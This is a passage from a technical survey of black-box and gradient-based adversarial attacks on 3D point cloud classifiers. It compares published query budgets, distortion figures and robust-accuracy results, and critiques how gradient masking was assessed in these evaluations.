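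The pull toward the original is essential in high dimensions. Suppose the current distance to the original is D and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01D, the setting Dong and colleagues use. With 3,072 coordinates, the noise adds about 0.31D² to the squared distance. Chance alignment with the direction of the original typically changes the squared distance by only about 0.02D², so without the pull almost every step would lead further away. But too strong a pull produces inputs that no longer fool the model, so Dong and colleagues strengthen it when more than a fifth of recent steps succeed and weaken it when fewer do.

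They compared this attack with Boundary Attack, a random walk along the edge of the misclassified region, and with the label-only version of NES. The table shows the typical change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, needed to stop the face recognition model SphereFace from matching two photos of the same person. The values are square roots of the reported mean squared errors.

| Queries | Evolutionary | Boundary Attack | Label-only NES |
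|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.152 | 0.374 |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.096 | 0.195 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.155 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.086 |

The evolutionary attack has a large advantage over Boundary Attack at 5,000 queries but almost none at 100,000. Label-only NES does badly because it needs about 1,000 queries per update. *EvolBA* (2024), a later label-only attack based on CMA-ES, also reports smaller perturbations than Boundary Attack.

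Much of the attack's speed comes from searching a coarse 45 × 45 image and enlarging the result to 112 × 112. On a point cloud, the attack would need another way to reduce the number of coordinates it searches. It could start from a cloud of another category, with each of its points paired to a point in the original. To match an ℓ∞ budget, a tester would also have to replace the ℓ2 distance with the largest coordinate change and count an object as fooled only if the final change is at most ε.

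## Query attacks that use the geometry of the object

SPSA, NES and most evolutionary attacks treat a point cloud as a list of 3,072 unrelated coordinates, so they need many queries to learn which ones to change. They also waste queries on changes that they could have ruled out from the object's shape. Moving a point that doesn't supply a maximum in the pooling step often leaves the output unchanged, and pushing points straight out of the surface creates stray points that a simple filter can remove. Geometric query attacks use the object's shape, and sometimes a second model, to choose which changes to test.

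Few such attacks exist. *NoPain* (2025) notes that most black-box work on point clouds relies on transfer, and *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) lists only one query attack, the shape-invariant attack described below.

### SimBA: one direction at a time

The shape-invariant attack builds on SimBA, an image attack from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019). SimBA tries a set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as one per pixel value, in random order, without estimating a gradient. For each direction, it adds a fixed-size step and queries the model. If the probability of the true category falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it moves on to the next direction.

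On a point cloud, the directions are the 3,072 coordinates, and one pass over all of them takes at most 6,144 queries. Because the directions are orthogonal, T accepted steps of size s produce a total change with an ℓ2 norm of exactly s√T. Larger steps therefore save queries but distort the object more.

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) added a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target and whose weights the attacker has. SimBA+ favours coordinates where the surrogate's gradient is large. SimBA++ alternates these single-coordinate trials with a transfer attack, which moves the whole input along the surrogate's gradient and uses a query to check whether the move helped.

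### The shape-invariant attack

In *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022), Huang, Dong and colleagues restrict each point to its tangent plane, the plane that touches the surface at that point.

1. Estimate the surface normal at each point from its nearest neighbours. The normal is the direction in which the neighbours spread out least.
2. Rotate the coordinates at each point so that the third axis lies along the normal. Fixing the third coordinate leaves two, which describe movement in the tangent plane.
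3. Compute the gradient of the CW loss on the surrogate. If its two tangent entries at point i are a and b, the point's sensitivity is √(a² + b²), the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the point slides along the plane. The same two entries give the direction of that movement.
4. Rank the points by sensitivity. This ranking is the sensitivity map.
5. Starting with the most sensitive point, move it by s in its chosen direction and query the target. If the probability of the true category doesn't fall, try the opposite direction. Keep whichever move helps.
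6. Stop when the target misclassifies the cloud or no points remain.

The attack now tries one direction per point instead of three, so a full pass takes at most about 2,048 queries. It tries both signs because the surrogate's direction may lie along the right line but point the wrong way.

The ranking is useful only if different models are sensitive to the same points. Huang and colleagues compared the top 30% of points across PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and CurveNet. On average, two models shared 75.8% of these points (30% expected by chance), and three models shared 40.3% (9% expected by chance). The full gradients overlapped much less.

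Huang and colleagues describe their method as the first query attack on point cloud recognition, although Sun and colleagues had already run SPSA and NES on PointNet. The table shows their main results on ModelNet40, with DGCNN as the surrogate and a step size of 0.32. The baseline is SimBA+, not the stronger SimBA++.

| Target | Attack | Success | Average queries | Chamfer (×10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (×10⁻²) |
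|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | SimBA | 94.9% | 683.8 | 3.05 | 4.80 |
| | SimBA+ | 95.5% | 603.4 | 3.41 | 8.21 |
| | Shape-invariant | 95.8% | 417.0 | 2.66 | 4.44 |
| PAConv | SimBA | 100.0% | 73.2 | 4.51 | 4.93 |
| | SimBA+ | 100.0% | 67.4 | 5.02 | 9.58 |
| | Shape-invariant | 100.0% | 53.9 | 3.89 | 4.58 |
| CurveNet | SimBA | 100.0% | 114.5 | 4.67 | 4.93 |
| | SimBA+ | 100.0% | 98.9 | 5.29 | 9.76 |
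| | Shape-invariant | 99.9% | 81.5 | 3.97 | 4.59 |

The shape-invariant attack needs 26–39% fewer queries than SimBA and distorts the objects slightly less. It averaged 29.9 queries on an undefended PointNet.

Much of this speed comes from the large step size. A point that moves 0.32 changes some coordinate by at least 0.18, over three times the usual budget of 0.05. If steps of 0.05 had a proportionally smaller effect, the attack would need at least 6.4 times as many, or about 345 queries for PAConv and 2,700 for PointNet++. The PointNet++ figure is more than a full pass allows.

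### What the surrogate adds and what the queries add

Plain SimBA uses no surrogate and still succeeds on 94.9% to 100% of the objects in the table. The high success rates therefore come from the queries and the large steps, while the surrogate and the tangent plane mainly reduce the number of queries. A weaker surrogate works almost as well. When Huang and colleagues replaced the DGCNN surrogate with PointNet, the average rose only from 53.9 to 55.3 queries on PAConv and from 81.5 to 86.6 on CurveNet, and success fell by one percentage point or less.

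Huang and colleagues also tried ranking points by how much the prediction changes when each point is deleted. On PointNet++, the attack using this ranking needed 987.9 queries on average and succeeded on 92.6% of objects, so it used more queries and succeeded less often than SimBA with its random order. Moving a point slightly can have very little effect on the prediction even if deleting it has a large one.

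These comparisons don't fully separate the surrogate's effect from that of the geometry, because the shape-invariant attack differs from SimBA in the order of the points, the direction of each move and the number of directions per point. A tester can separate the two effects by adding a run with random tangent directions in random order, which needs no surrogate. The difference in results between that run and the full attack is the surrogate's contribution. Applying all the surrogate's moves at once and querying the target once shows how well those moves work without feedback.

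Yang and colleagues break down their results on images in more detail. Against Inception v3, the transfer attack alone succeeded on 49.0% of images, and SimBA alone succeeded on 97.8% with an average of 874.5 queries. Using the surrogate to choose coordinates cut the average to 725.2 queries, and adding the transfer steps cut it to 295.7. Most of the saving came from following the surrogate's gradient directly, which the shape-invariant attack never does. This probably would not help as much on point clouds, because the gradients of different point cloud models overlap so little.

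Query attacks may be able to get some of the benefit of a surrogate without using one. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) found that a fixed set of directions derived from surrogate gradients worked clearly better than changing single pixels, but generally no better than a standard set of smooth wave patterns, which requires no model. The attacks below use the point cloud equivalent of these patterns.

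### Attacks that see only the label

SimBA needs to know whether a probability has fallen, which a label alone doesn't show. *3DHacker* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) needs only labels. It starts from a cloud that already fools the model, as in the label-only attack on face recognition, and moves that cloud closer to the original in three stages.

3DHacker creates a starting cloud that still resembles the original by mixing the original with an object from another category. It links each point in a cloud to its ten nearest neighbours and applies a graph Fourier transform, which rewrites the coordinates as a sum of patterns over this network. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the surface and carry the overall shape, while high-frequency patterns vary from point to point and carry fine detail. The attack mixes these patterns rather than the coordinates because the clouds are unordered,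 so averaging their coordinates would pair unrelated points and ruin both shapes. It gives the original a weight of 0.85 at low frequencies and 0.2 at high ones, then converts the result back into coordinates. It repeats this with several other objects and keeps the least distorted mixture that the model misclassifies.

**Finding the boundary.** The predicted label changes somewhere on the straight line between the original and the mixture. A binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. Ten queries locate the change to within a thousandth of the line's length.

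To move along the decision boundary, the attack makes 50 copies of the boundary cloud, adds a small random change to each, and queries the model on the results. It gives a change a weight of +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it doesn't. The weighted average of the changes points roughly into the misclassified region. The attack takes a step in that direction and then searches back towards the original, which usually ends at a boundary cloud with less distortion. When this no longer reduces the distortion, the attack changes the cloud's frequency patterns instead, which moves many points together and can make further reductions possible.

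The frequency patterns clearly lower the final ℓ2 norm on PointNet. It was 0.86 with them, 1.44 with coordinate mixing, and 1.58 without the frequency steps.

3DHacker makes 50 queries in each of 200 rounds, or 10,000 per object, not counting the binary searches. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024) extended the method to use fewer queries in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*. They learn the mixing weights in advance by training a small network to tell mixed clouds from real ones. This training requires example objects but no queries to the target. They also replace the search back along a straight line with a search along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original cloud to the current boundary cloud. Every other point on the semicircle is closer to the original than the current cloud is, so any misclassified cloud found there is an improvement.

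Liu and colleagues report an average of 2,405 queries on PointNet, compared with 13,392 for the older search. Finding the first boundary cloud took 124 of these queries, and reducing the distortion took the rest. However, this total doesn't match the stated settings. With 30√t random changes in round t, 100 rounds would need about 20,100 queries for the direction estimates alone. Anyone using the attack under a query limit would need to count the calls to the model directly.

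Liu and Hu's *Seeing is Not Believing* attacks models that locate a described object in a room. It gives more weight to random changes that fool the model, because the changes largely cancel out when weighted equally.

### Distortion beside the white-box attacks

Both papers compare distortion at a success rate of 100%, using 250 correctly classified objects from ten ModelNet40 categories. The table shows their results for PointNet. Both square the distances between points and compute the Chamfer distance as an average instead of a sum.

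| Attack | Access | Hausdorff | Chamfer | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Weights | 0.1853 | 0.1326 | 0.79 |
| PGD | Weights | 0.1322 | 0.1329 | 0.74 |
| 3D-Adv | Weights | 0.0105 | 0.0003 | 0.55 |
| Shape-invariant, white-box | Weights | 0.0204 | 0.0002 | 0.76 |
| Shape-invariant, query | Scores | 0.0431 | 0.0003 | 0.94 |
| 3DHacker | Labels | 0.0136 | 0.0017 | 0.86 |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels | 0.0123 | 0.0011 | 0.81 |

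The label-only attacks distort the object about a tenth as much as PGD when measured by Hausdorff distance, but more than PGD when measured by the ℓ2 norm. They move nearly every point a little, which keeps the largest displacement small but adds up over the whole cloud.

PGD is also a weak baseline in the table above. Huang and colleagues ran PGD on the same model and dataset, also with 100% success, and measured a Chamfer distance of 0.0007, about 190 times smaller than the table's value. A difference in the metric can't explain this gap, because the two papers' figures for the white-box shape-invariant attack agree. The table also gives PGD a larger Chamfer distance, which is an average, than Hausdorff distance, which is a maximum, and the definitions rule this out. Compared with Huang and colleagues' PGD results, 3DHacker still has a smaller Hausdorff distance (0.0136 against 0.0305)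 but a larger Chamfer distance. The table therefore doesn't show that label-only attacks are stronger than gradient attacks.

A further problem is that the two papers report identical baseline figures even though they define success differently. Tao and colleagues count any wrong category as a success, while Liu and colleagues require a chosen one, which is harder.

### Why 100% success does not mean 0% robust accuracy

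For each object, PGD at ε = 0.05 either finds an error within that budget or fails. A minimum-distortion attack such as 3DHacker has no preset budget and searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It starts from a mixture of the object with another one, and any accurate classifier will stop labeling a chair "chair" once enough of a lamp is mixed into it. The attack could therefore have a 100% success rate even against a perfectly robust model.

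Average distortion doesn't determine robust accuracy either. Suppose the smallest change the attack finds is 0.02 for half the correctly classified objects and 0.10 for the other half. The average is 0.06, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 is half the clean accuracy. If the smallest change were 0.06 for every object, the average would be the same, but robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy.

To convert the results, a tester needs the smallest change for each object in the norm of the budget:

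robust accuracy at ε = clean accuracy × share of correctly classified objects whose smallest change found exceeds ε

Filtering the results of an ℓ2 attack by an ℓ∞ budget makes the attack look weaker than it could be, because a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm can move one point far outside the budget.

The published averages do allow one check. If no coordinate moves more than 0.05, no point moves further than the corner of its cube, so the squared Hausdorff distance can't exceed 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075. On PointNet, both label-only attacks have averages above 0.012, so at least some of their successes lie outside the budget. More queries bring the distance down slowly:

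| Queries on PointNet | Success | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.4% | 0.0354 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000 | 94.2% | 0.0216 | 0.0024 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 0.0105 | 0.0009 |

Liu and colleagues report that by 2,000 queries the attack has fooled the model on every object, but its average Hausdorff distance is still about twice the maximum that ε = 0.05 allows.

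### A general attack or a geometric one

A geometric attack saves queries by ruling out most possible changes to the input in advance. If it rules out every change that would fool the classifier, it will fail however many queries it gets. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off on images by running SimBA with single pixels and with low-frequency wave patterns. In targeted attacks, the wave patterns cut the median number of queries from 7,038 to 4,854, but they failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while single pixels succeeded on every image.

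The shape-invariant attack can miss adversarial inputs for several reasons. It never moves a point along the normal, although an ℓ∞ budget allows it. It moves each point along only one line, which is computed on the unmodified cloud and not updated as the cloud changes. At edges and corners, the estimated normals can be inaccurate, and a step along the tangent plane can leave the surface.

The target may also depend on different points than the surrogate does. Levi and Gilboa (2023), in *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, trained classifiers on only the 600 most influential or the 600 least influential points of each cloud. Accuracy on clean data was 91.1% and 91.0%, respectively, so a model can classify well while relying on points that an ordinary surrogate would rank low. They also report that making a model ignore its most influential points defends it against the shape-invariant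 attack better than earlier methods did. If the attack ranks points with an ordinary surrogate, some of that gain may come from a poor ranking rather than real robustness.

SPSA and NES make weaker assumptions than geometric attacks. They mainly require the loss to change measurably at the chosen probe size. Their failures are easier to interpret, because rerunning them with a larger query budget can show whether they failed only for lack of queries. A sensible test runs the geometric attack first, because it needs few queries, then uses the remaining queries to run a general attack on the objects where the first one failed, and counts an object as robust only if both attacks fail.

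To run the shape-invariant attack at ε = 0.05, the tester has to scale each move so that its largest coordinate change is 0.05, then allow further passes with new directions. A single pass uses up to 2,048 queries, so a limit of 2,000 rules out a second pass on difficult objects.

### Adversarially trained models

The published tests of these query attacks do not include adversarial training, the defence for which the comparison with gradient attacks matters most. Huang and colleagues tested their attack on models that drop points at random or delete outliers, as did Tao and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on the same defences, as well as on denoising methods and a specially designed classifier.

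Huang and colleagues tested the white-box version on an adversarially trained PointNet, where it succeeded on 90.0% of objects, compared with 99.8% without the defence. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.16, so the result is weak evidence about robustness at 0.05.

The image results don't fill the gap. Yang and colleagues found that SimBA fooled an adversarially trained Inception v3 on 98.0% of images with an average of 978.0 queries, almost as easily as it fooled the undefended model. But their ℓ2 budget was so large that the defence offered almost no protection against any of the stronger query attacks.

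## Gradient and query attacks compared on one model: PointNet with nine pooling operations

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models, budgets and definitions of success vary. Sun and colleagues avoided most of these problems by running three gradient attacks and three query attacks, all at an ε of 0.05, on adversarially trained versions of PointNet that differ mainly in their pooling step. The gradient attacks were far more effective, which Sun and colleagues took as a sign that their most robust version does not depend on gradient masking. The comparison gives little support for this conclusion, though it may be true.

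### Nine ways to merge the points

PointNet's features form a matrix with a row for each of 1,024 points and a column for each of 1,024 features. Pooling reduces this matrix to a single row. Sun and colleagues removed PointNet's two alignment sub-networks and its dropout layers, which switch off random units during training, then tried nine pooling operations.

Three of them are fixed rules with no trainable weights: max and median pooling, described earlier, and sum pooling, which adds up each column.

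Another three use attention, which gives each point a learned weight. If fᵢ is the list of features for point i, the pooled result is

g = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

where the weights aᵢ are positive and add up to 1. In the simplest version, ATT, a small network computes each weight from the features of the point. ATT-GATE adds a second set of trainable weights that can turn parts of that network up or down. PMA runs several attention computations side by side. ATT has to give a point the same weight in all 1,024 features, even if the point matters for one feature and not for another. Sun and colleagues think this restriction explains why attention did little better than a plain sum.

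The last three operations sort each column from largest to smallest. Each row then stands for a rank, such as the largest or the tenth largest value, instead of a point, so the model can treat the rows differently and still ignore the original order of the points. FSPool learns a separate weight for every rank in every column and adds up the weighted values. It would match max pooling if the first rank had a weight of 1 and the others 0, and sum pooling if every rank had a weight of 1. SoftPool first cuts the features to eight per point. For each feature, it sorts the points by that feature's value, keeps the top 32 and summarises them with a convolution, a layer of learned weighted sums.

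Sun and colleagues designed DeepSym themselves. It first applies a linear transformation to the features, because the preceding ReLU units set many values to zero and these ties would make sorting unstable. It then sorts each column and passes it through a five-layer network that reduces 1,024 values to 512, 128, 32, 8 and then 1. All columns share this network, so the whole classifier has fewer trainable weights with DeepSym (1.41 million) than with FSPool (1.86 million), despite the extra layers.

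Sun and colleagues expected sorting to help adversarial training because of how the gradient flows. Max pooling sends each feature's gradient to only one of the 1,024 points. Sum pooling sends it to every point but cannot give a suspicious value less weight. Sorting with learned weights can do both. In their survey, Naderi and Bajić repeat the finding that fixed pooling weakens adversarial training.

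### The results

The table shows robust accuracy at ε = 0.05, with the query attacks on the left and the gradient attacks on the right. BIM and MIM ran for 200 steps.

| Pooling | SPSA | NES | Evolutionary | FGSM | BIM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 69.2% | 67.1% | 53.4% | 72.8% | 24.3% | 23.5% |
| Median | 71.1% | 65.2% | 57.8% | 77.6% | 23.3% | 14.5% |
| Sum | 65.3% | 62.3% | 52.7% | 44.4% | 33.5% | 37.5% |
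| ATT | 68.1% | 64.8% | 55.9% | 43.1% | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| ATT-GATE | 70.2% | 65.9% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| PMA | 67.2% | 64.1% | 53.4% | 47.2% | 31.9% | 30.1% |
| FSPool | 72.8% | 71.9% | 69.9% | 61.3% | 45.4% | 48.0% |
| SoftPool | 69.2% | 68.5% | 70.0% | 62.1% | 47.6% | 45.1% |
| DeepSym | 72.4% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 61.4% | 52.5% | 55.4% |

BIM and MIM both lower accuracy more than every query attack in all nine rows. The stronger of the two leaves accuracy between 19 and 43 percentage points lower than the best query attack does. MIM is stronger in five rows and BIM in four. The largest difference between them is on median pooling, where MIM's momentum lowers accuracy by a further 8.8 points.

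FGSM is weaker than all three query attacks on max and median pooling, but stronger than all three on the other seven operations. Under max and median pooling, most points start without a gradient, and the iterative attacks gain 49 and 63 points over FGSM, compared with 9 to 17 points under the other operations.

Median pooling is the most robust of the nine operations under FGSM but the least robust under MIM, so relying on FGSM would have led to the wrong choice of model.

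Evolutionary search is the strongest query attack for seven of the nine pooling operations. It is the weakest for SoftPool and DeepSym, but it trails NES there by at most 1.5 points, so sampling error could explain the order. NES beats SPSA for every pooling operation, by up to 5.9 points, which suggests that the two attacks used different settings rather than that NES is the better method.

DeepSym has the best worst-case result of the nine, at 52.5%, compared with 45.4% for FSPool and 23.5% for max pooling. The table gives one figure per cell, with no spread across training runs. DeepSym's lead over max pooling is large enough that this doesn't matter, but its seven-point lead over FSPool is less certain.

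### SPSA and NES barely tell the models apart

Max pooling and SoftPool have the same robust accuracy under SPSA, 69.2%, but under BIM max pooling keeps 24.3% and SoftPool 47.6%. Median pooling ranks third of the nine operations under SPSA, above SoftPool, even though MIM can fool the median model on 85.5% of the test objects.

Across the nine pooling operations, results differ by at most 7.5 points under SPSA and 9.8 under NES, but by up to 40.9 under MIM. A tester who used only SPSA would conclude that the choice of pooling hardly matters.

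Evolutionary search does better in this respect, leaving the three sorting-based models with 69.9% to 73.1% accuracy and the other six with 52.7% to 57.8%. Because the search uses no gradients, the 12-point gap between the groups suggests that sorting makes the model harder to fool.

### What each attack was allowed to spend

Sun and colleagues write in their main text that they used two score-based attacks, SPSA and NES, and one decision-based attack, the evolutionary search, each with 2,000 queries per object. The evolutionary search settings in their appendix do not match this description.

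In the appendix, the search starts with 32 random perturbations, ranks them by the loss, keeps the best four and repeats this for up to 2,000 generations. This is a score-based attack, because an attacker who sees only labels cannot compute the loss. Sun and colleagues cite Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) for it, but *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* lists a different evolutionary attack, the face recognition attack described earlier. That attack needs only labels and looks for the smallest change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that fools the model. The attack in the appendix instead tries to raise the loss within a fixed budget.

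The number of queries also differs. Evaluating 32 candidates in each of 2,000 generations takes 64,000 queries, or about 56,000 if the four survivors keep their old scores, while SPSA and NES had 2,000. If the appendix is right, the evolutionary search had around 30 times as many queries as SPSA or NES, so its seven wins are weak evidence of which method searches better.

"2,000 generations" may also be a slip for 2,000 queries. Sun and colleagues say they limited SPSA and NES because of their computing resources, so a much larger allowance for the evolutionary attack would be odd. But 2,000 queries would allow only about 62 generations, and the attack's lead over NES would then be harder to explain, since NES should make better use of the same number of queries on a smooth loss. The published settings do not show which reading is correct, so anyone citing the evolutionary column should give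 both figures.

The size of the mutations would also affect the strength of the search, but the appendix doesn't give it. Sun and colleagues draw the first perturbations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, on objects that are only 2 units wide. If the attack then clips them to the budget of 0.05, about 96% of the coordinates end up at the edge of the budget, which is a reasonable start. But if the later mutations are equally large, a coordinate at one edge has a 46% chance of jumping to the opposite edge in each generation. Children would then inherit almost nothing from their parents, and the search would be little better than random sampling.

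SPSA and NES had too few queries. Their 2,000 queries allowed at most 62 steps with estimated gradients, while BIM took 200 steps with exact gradients. Estimating the gradients for those 200 steps by shifting one coordinate at a time would take more than 600,000 queries per object.

For comparison, black-box attacks on images can easily need more than 100,000 queries, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences.

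### Which trained models were these?

Sun and colleagues trained PointNet on ModelNet40 in several ways: with seven PGD steps per training input, with 20, and with seven but without the random rotations that PointNet's code normally applies to the training data. They do not state which of these models they used to compare six attacks. The comparison does not include PGD, so a figure for PGD has to come from another part of the paper and may describe a different model.

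Here is the BIM column for three of the models beside the two sets of PGD results. All PGD figures come from a 200-step attack at ε = 0.05.

| Pooling | BIM, from the comparison | PGD, seven-step training | PGD, 20-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 24.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |
| SoftPool | 47.6% | 30.1% | 40.5% |
| DeepSym | 52.5% | 33.6% | 47.0% |

PGD should do better than BIM here because Sun and colleagues gave it steps 20 times as long. If the comparison used the seven-step models, PGD's advantage would be 8 points on max pooling but 19 on DeepSym. If it used the 20-step models, the advantage would be between 5 and 7 points on all three. The 20-step models seem more likely, because the second pattern looks more natural and the appendix describes the attack settings right after other tests on those models. This evidence is only circumstantial, so the PGD figures need a warning if they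 appear in the same table as the other six attacks.

For the same reason, it is uncertain how much the query attacks lowered accuracy. The comparison lists no clean accuracy, but the seven-step max-pooling model classified 80.5% of unmodified objects correctly. If that is the model in the table, SPSA caused errors on only about 11% of the test objects, and the remaining errors were there before the attack.

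### Does a weak query attack rule out gradient masking?

Sun and colleagues observe that the query attacks were less effective than the gradient attacks. Citing the guide by Carlini and colleagues, they infer from this that adversarial training with DeepSym improves robustness "without gradient obfuscation".

Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison in their guide, and they call it strong evidence of gradient masking when a query attack outperforms a gradient attack. But they offer the comparison as a way to catch bad evaluations. They warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy all of them.

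The logic is easier to follow with symbols. Let R be the true robust accuracy, meaning the share of objects for which no adversarial input exists within the budget. Let G be the accuracy measured under a gradient attack, Q the accuracy under a query attack, and B the share of objects that survive both. An attack can miss adversarial inputs but cannot invent them, so

R ≤ B ≤ G and R ≤ B ≤ Q

The gradient attack overstates robustness by G − R. R is unknown, but G − R is at least G − B, the share of objects that only the query attack fooled. If Q is lower than G, this share must be greater than zero, so the gradient attack must have overstated robustness. Anyone can check this using the adversarial input that the query attack found for each of these objects.

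When Q is higher than G, G − B can't be worked out from the totals, and even if it were zero, we still wouldn't know how far both attacks are from R. The query attack may have failed because there were no adversarial examples left to find, or because it could not find them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, start from the same two explanations for any failed attack.

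The table shows that most of SPSA's failures happened because it missed adversarial inputs that existed. On max pooling, MIM leaves 23.5% accuracy and SPSA leaves 69.2%, so SPSA missed adversarial inputs that MIM found for at least 45.7% of the test objects. On DeepSym, the figure is at least 19.9%. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether a test would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. SPSA with 2,000 queries usually didn't. The wider the gap between the two families, the less the query attack can reveal about what the gradient attack missed, which is the reverse of how Sun and colleagues read it.

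Imagine a DeepSym model that is really as fragile as the max-pooling model but has masked gradients, so that BIM still reports 52.5%. On the max-pooling model, the three query attacks reported 69.2%, 67.1% and 53.4%. If they did equally well on the imaginary model, all three would still lose to BIM, and the inference would clear a model whose true robustness was less than half of the reported figure. (The real DeepSym model scored 73.1% under evolutionary search, about 20 points above max pooling, and this is a better argument for its robustness than the fact that the query attacks lost.)

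The same rule can be tested on FGSM, which is known to be a weak attack. FGSM beats all three query attacks in seven of the nine rows, so by the rule it should have found nearly all the weaknesses in those seven models. Yet BIM or MIM lowers accuracy by another 9 to 17 points in every one of them. On median pooling, the query attacks also fail to reveal a problem with BIM, although MIM shows that BIM overstates robustness by at least 8.8 points.

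The rule can also give a false alarm. On max pooling, SPSA beats FGSM by 3.6 points. Someone who ran only those two attacks might suspect gradient masking, but BIM uses the same gradients and brings accuracy down to 24.3%, so the gradients were fine and FGSM's single step was too few. When a query attack beats a gradient attack, the gradient attack has always missed some adversarial examples, but this points to masking only if the gradient attack was strong.

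When a query attack loses to a gradient attack, the result is stronger evidence against gradient masking if the query attack usually exposes masking where it exists. Suppose the probability of masking is 50% before the test. A loss lowers it to 47% if the query attack exposes masking in 10% of the models that have it, and to about 5% if it exposes masking in 95% of them. Sun and colleagues' query attacks are much closer to the 10% case.

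None of this shows that DeepSym masks its gradients. Sorting passes a gradient to every point, and the design has no rounding or random step. Accuracy under PGD also usually stopped falling after about 200 steps for every pooling operation except the median. These facts give better reason to trust the gradient attacks than the query results do.

### Runs that would make the inference sound

The first missing result is the number of test objects on which both attacks fooled the model. If the max-pooling model's clean accuracy was 80.5%, evolutionary search fooled it on 27.1% of the test objects, while it still classified 23.5% correctly under MIM. These totals would allow the search to have fooled the model on all of that 23.5%, leaving a combined accuracy of zero. That is very unlikely, since objects that are hard for one attack tend to be hard for others, but only the results for each object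 can rule it out. Sun and colleagues must have had these results when they computed the table, so they could have reported the overlap without running new attacks.

Uesato and colleagues did report it for their adversarially trained image model. They also compared the final loss that the two attacks reached on each image, which shows whether the attacks came equally close to succeeding even when both failed. Although their SPSA attack had a far larger query budget than the query attack on PointNet, they called the evidence "far from conclusive".

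A sound test of DeepSym would begin with a stronger gradient attack on the same trained model: PGD with long steps, a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, and at least the ten random starts that Carlini and colleagues suggest. The query attack would then be needed only on the objects that the model still classifies correctly, because only those matter for testing whether it masks gradients.

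A random sample of 200 survivors would be enough for a useful answer. At 200,000 queries each, the attack would take 40 million evaluations. Sun and colleagues measured 3.10 milliseconds per object for DeepSym, so the run would take about 34 hours on one graphics card, and less with large batches. If the attack fooled none of the 200, the tester could be 95% confident that it would fool fewer than 1.5% of all survivors. That would lower a robust accuracy of 50% by less than one percentage point.

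The tester should also plot accuracy against the number of queries, because results at a single query limit can be misleading. In tests on images, Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can change with the perturbation budget or the number of iterations.

A flat curve may only mean that the attack is stuck, so the result needs a control. The max-pooling model is a convenient one because the MIM results already show that at most 23.5% of its objects are robust. If a query attack stalls at 60% on that model, it is not a reliable test of DeepSym's robustness.

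Zimmermann and colleagues developed a control that works on the defended model itself. For PointNet with an ordinary final layer, it would go like this:

1. Take one test object and generate many randomly shifted copies, some well inside the perturbation budget and some exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all the copies through the model, up to the layer before the last, and record the features.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two outputs, and train it to separate the inner copies from the edge copies. Skip the object if it can't separate them perfectly.
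4. Run the original attack on this new model, starting from the unmodified object.

The new model assigns the edge copies to a different class from the original object, so each is an adversarial input within the budget. An attack that finds none is too weak, whatever its result on the real model. To check that the task isn't trivial, the tester also tries about as many random shifts as the attack uses queries. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published image defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. The test doesn't depend on how the attack works, so the same procedure can be used for PGD, SPSA and evolutionary search.

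An attack that passes the test may still be too weak. The new model keeps nearly all of the old one's layers, but its planted adversarial inputs may be easier to find than the natural ones.

Transfer attacks would add a check that needs neither DeepSym's gradients nor many queries. Carlini and colleagues advise building the adversarial inputs on a model as similar as possible to the target. Eight such models already exist here, identical to DeepSym's except around the pooling step. Testing the inputs from all eight takes eight evaluations per object. If any of them fooled DeepSym on objects it had still classified correctly under PGD, that would immediately reveal a failure of the gradient attack.

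These runs can only lower the upper bound on R or make it more believable. A lower bound requires a proof that no shift within the budget changes the prediction. Carlini and colleagues recommend such proofs where feasible, but note that they often require too much computation, even for networks of modest size, unless the designers built the network with verification in mind.

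## When query attacks beat gradient attacks: adversarially trained DGCNN and PCT

In the PointNet comparison, the iterative gradient attacks beat every query attack. A later experiment on adversarially trained DGCNN and PCT models found the opposite, with two query attacks succeeding on most of the objects on which PGD had failed. An earlier study had judged DGCNN the most robust of three architectures. The suspected cause of the reversal is the kNN layer in DGCNN and PCT, which PointNet lacks.

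### The 2021 training results

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, adversarially trained PointNet, DGCNN and PCT to classify objects in ModelNet40. They first trained some of the networks on a self-supervised task, whose correct answers come from the data rather than from human labels. The most useful task was a jigsaw, in which a program cuts the cloud into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffles them, and the network predicts which cube each point came from. The other tasks were predicting how far the object had been rotated, and compressing the cloud and rebuilding it.

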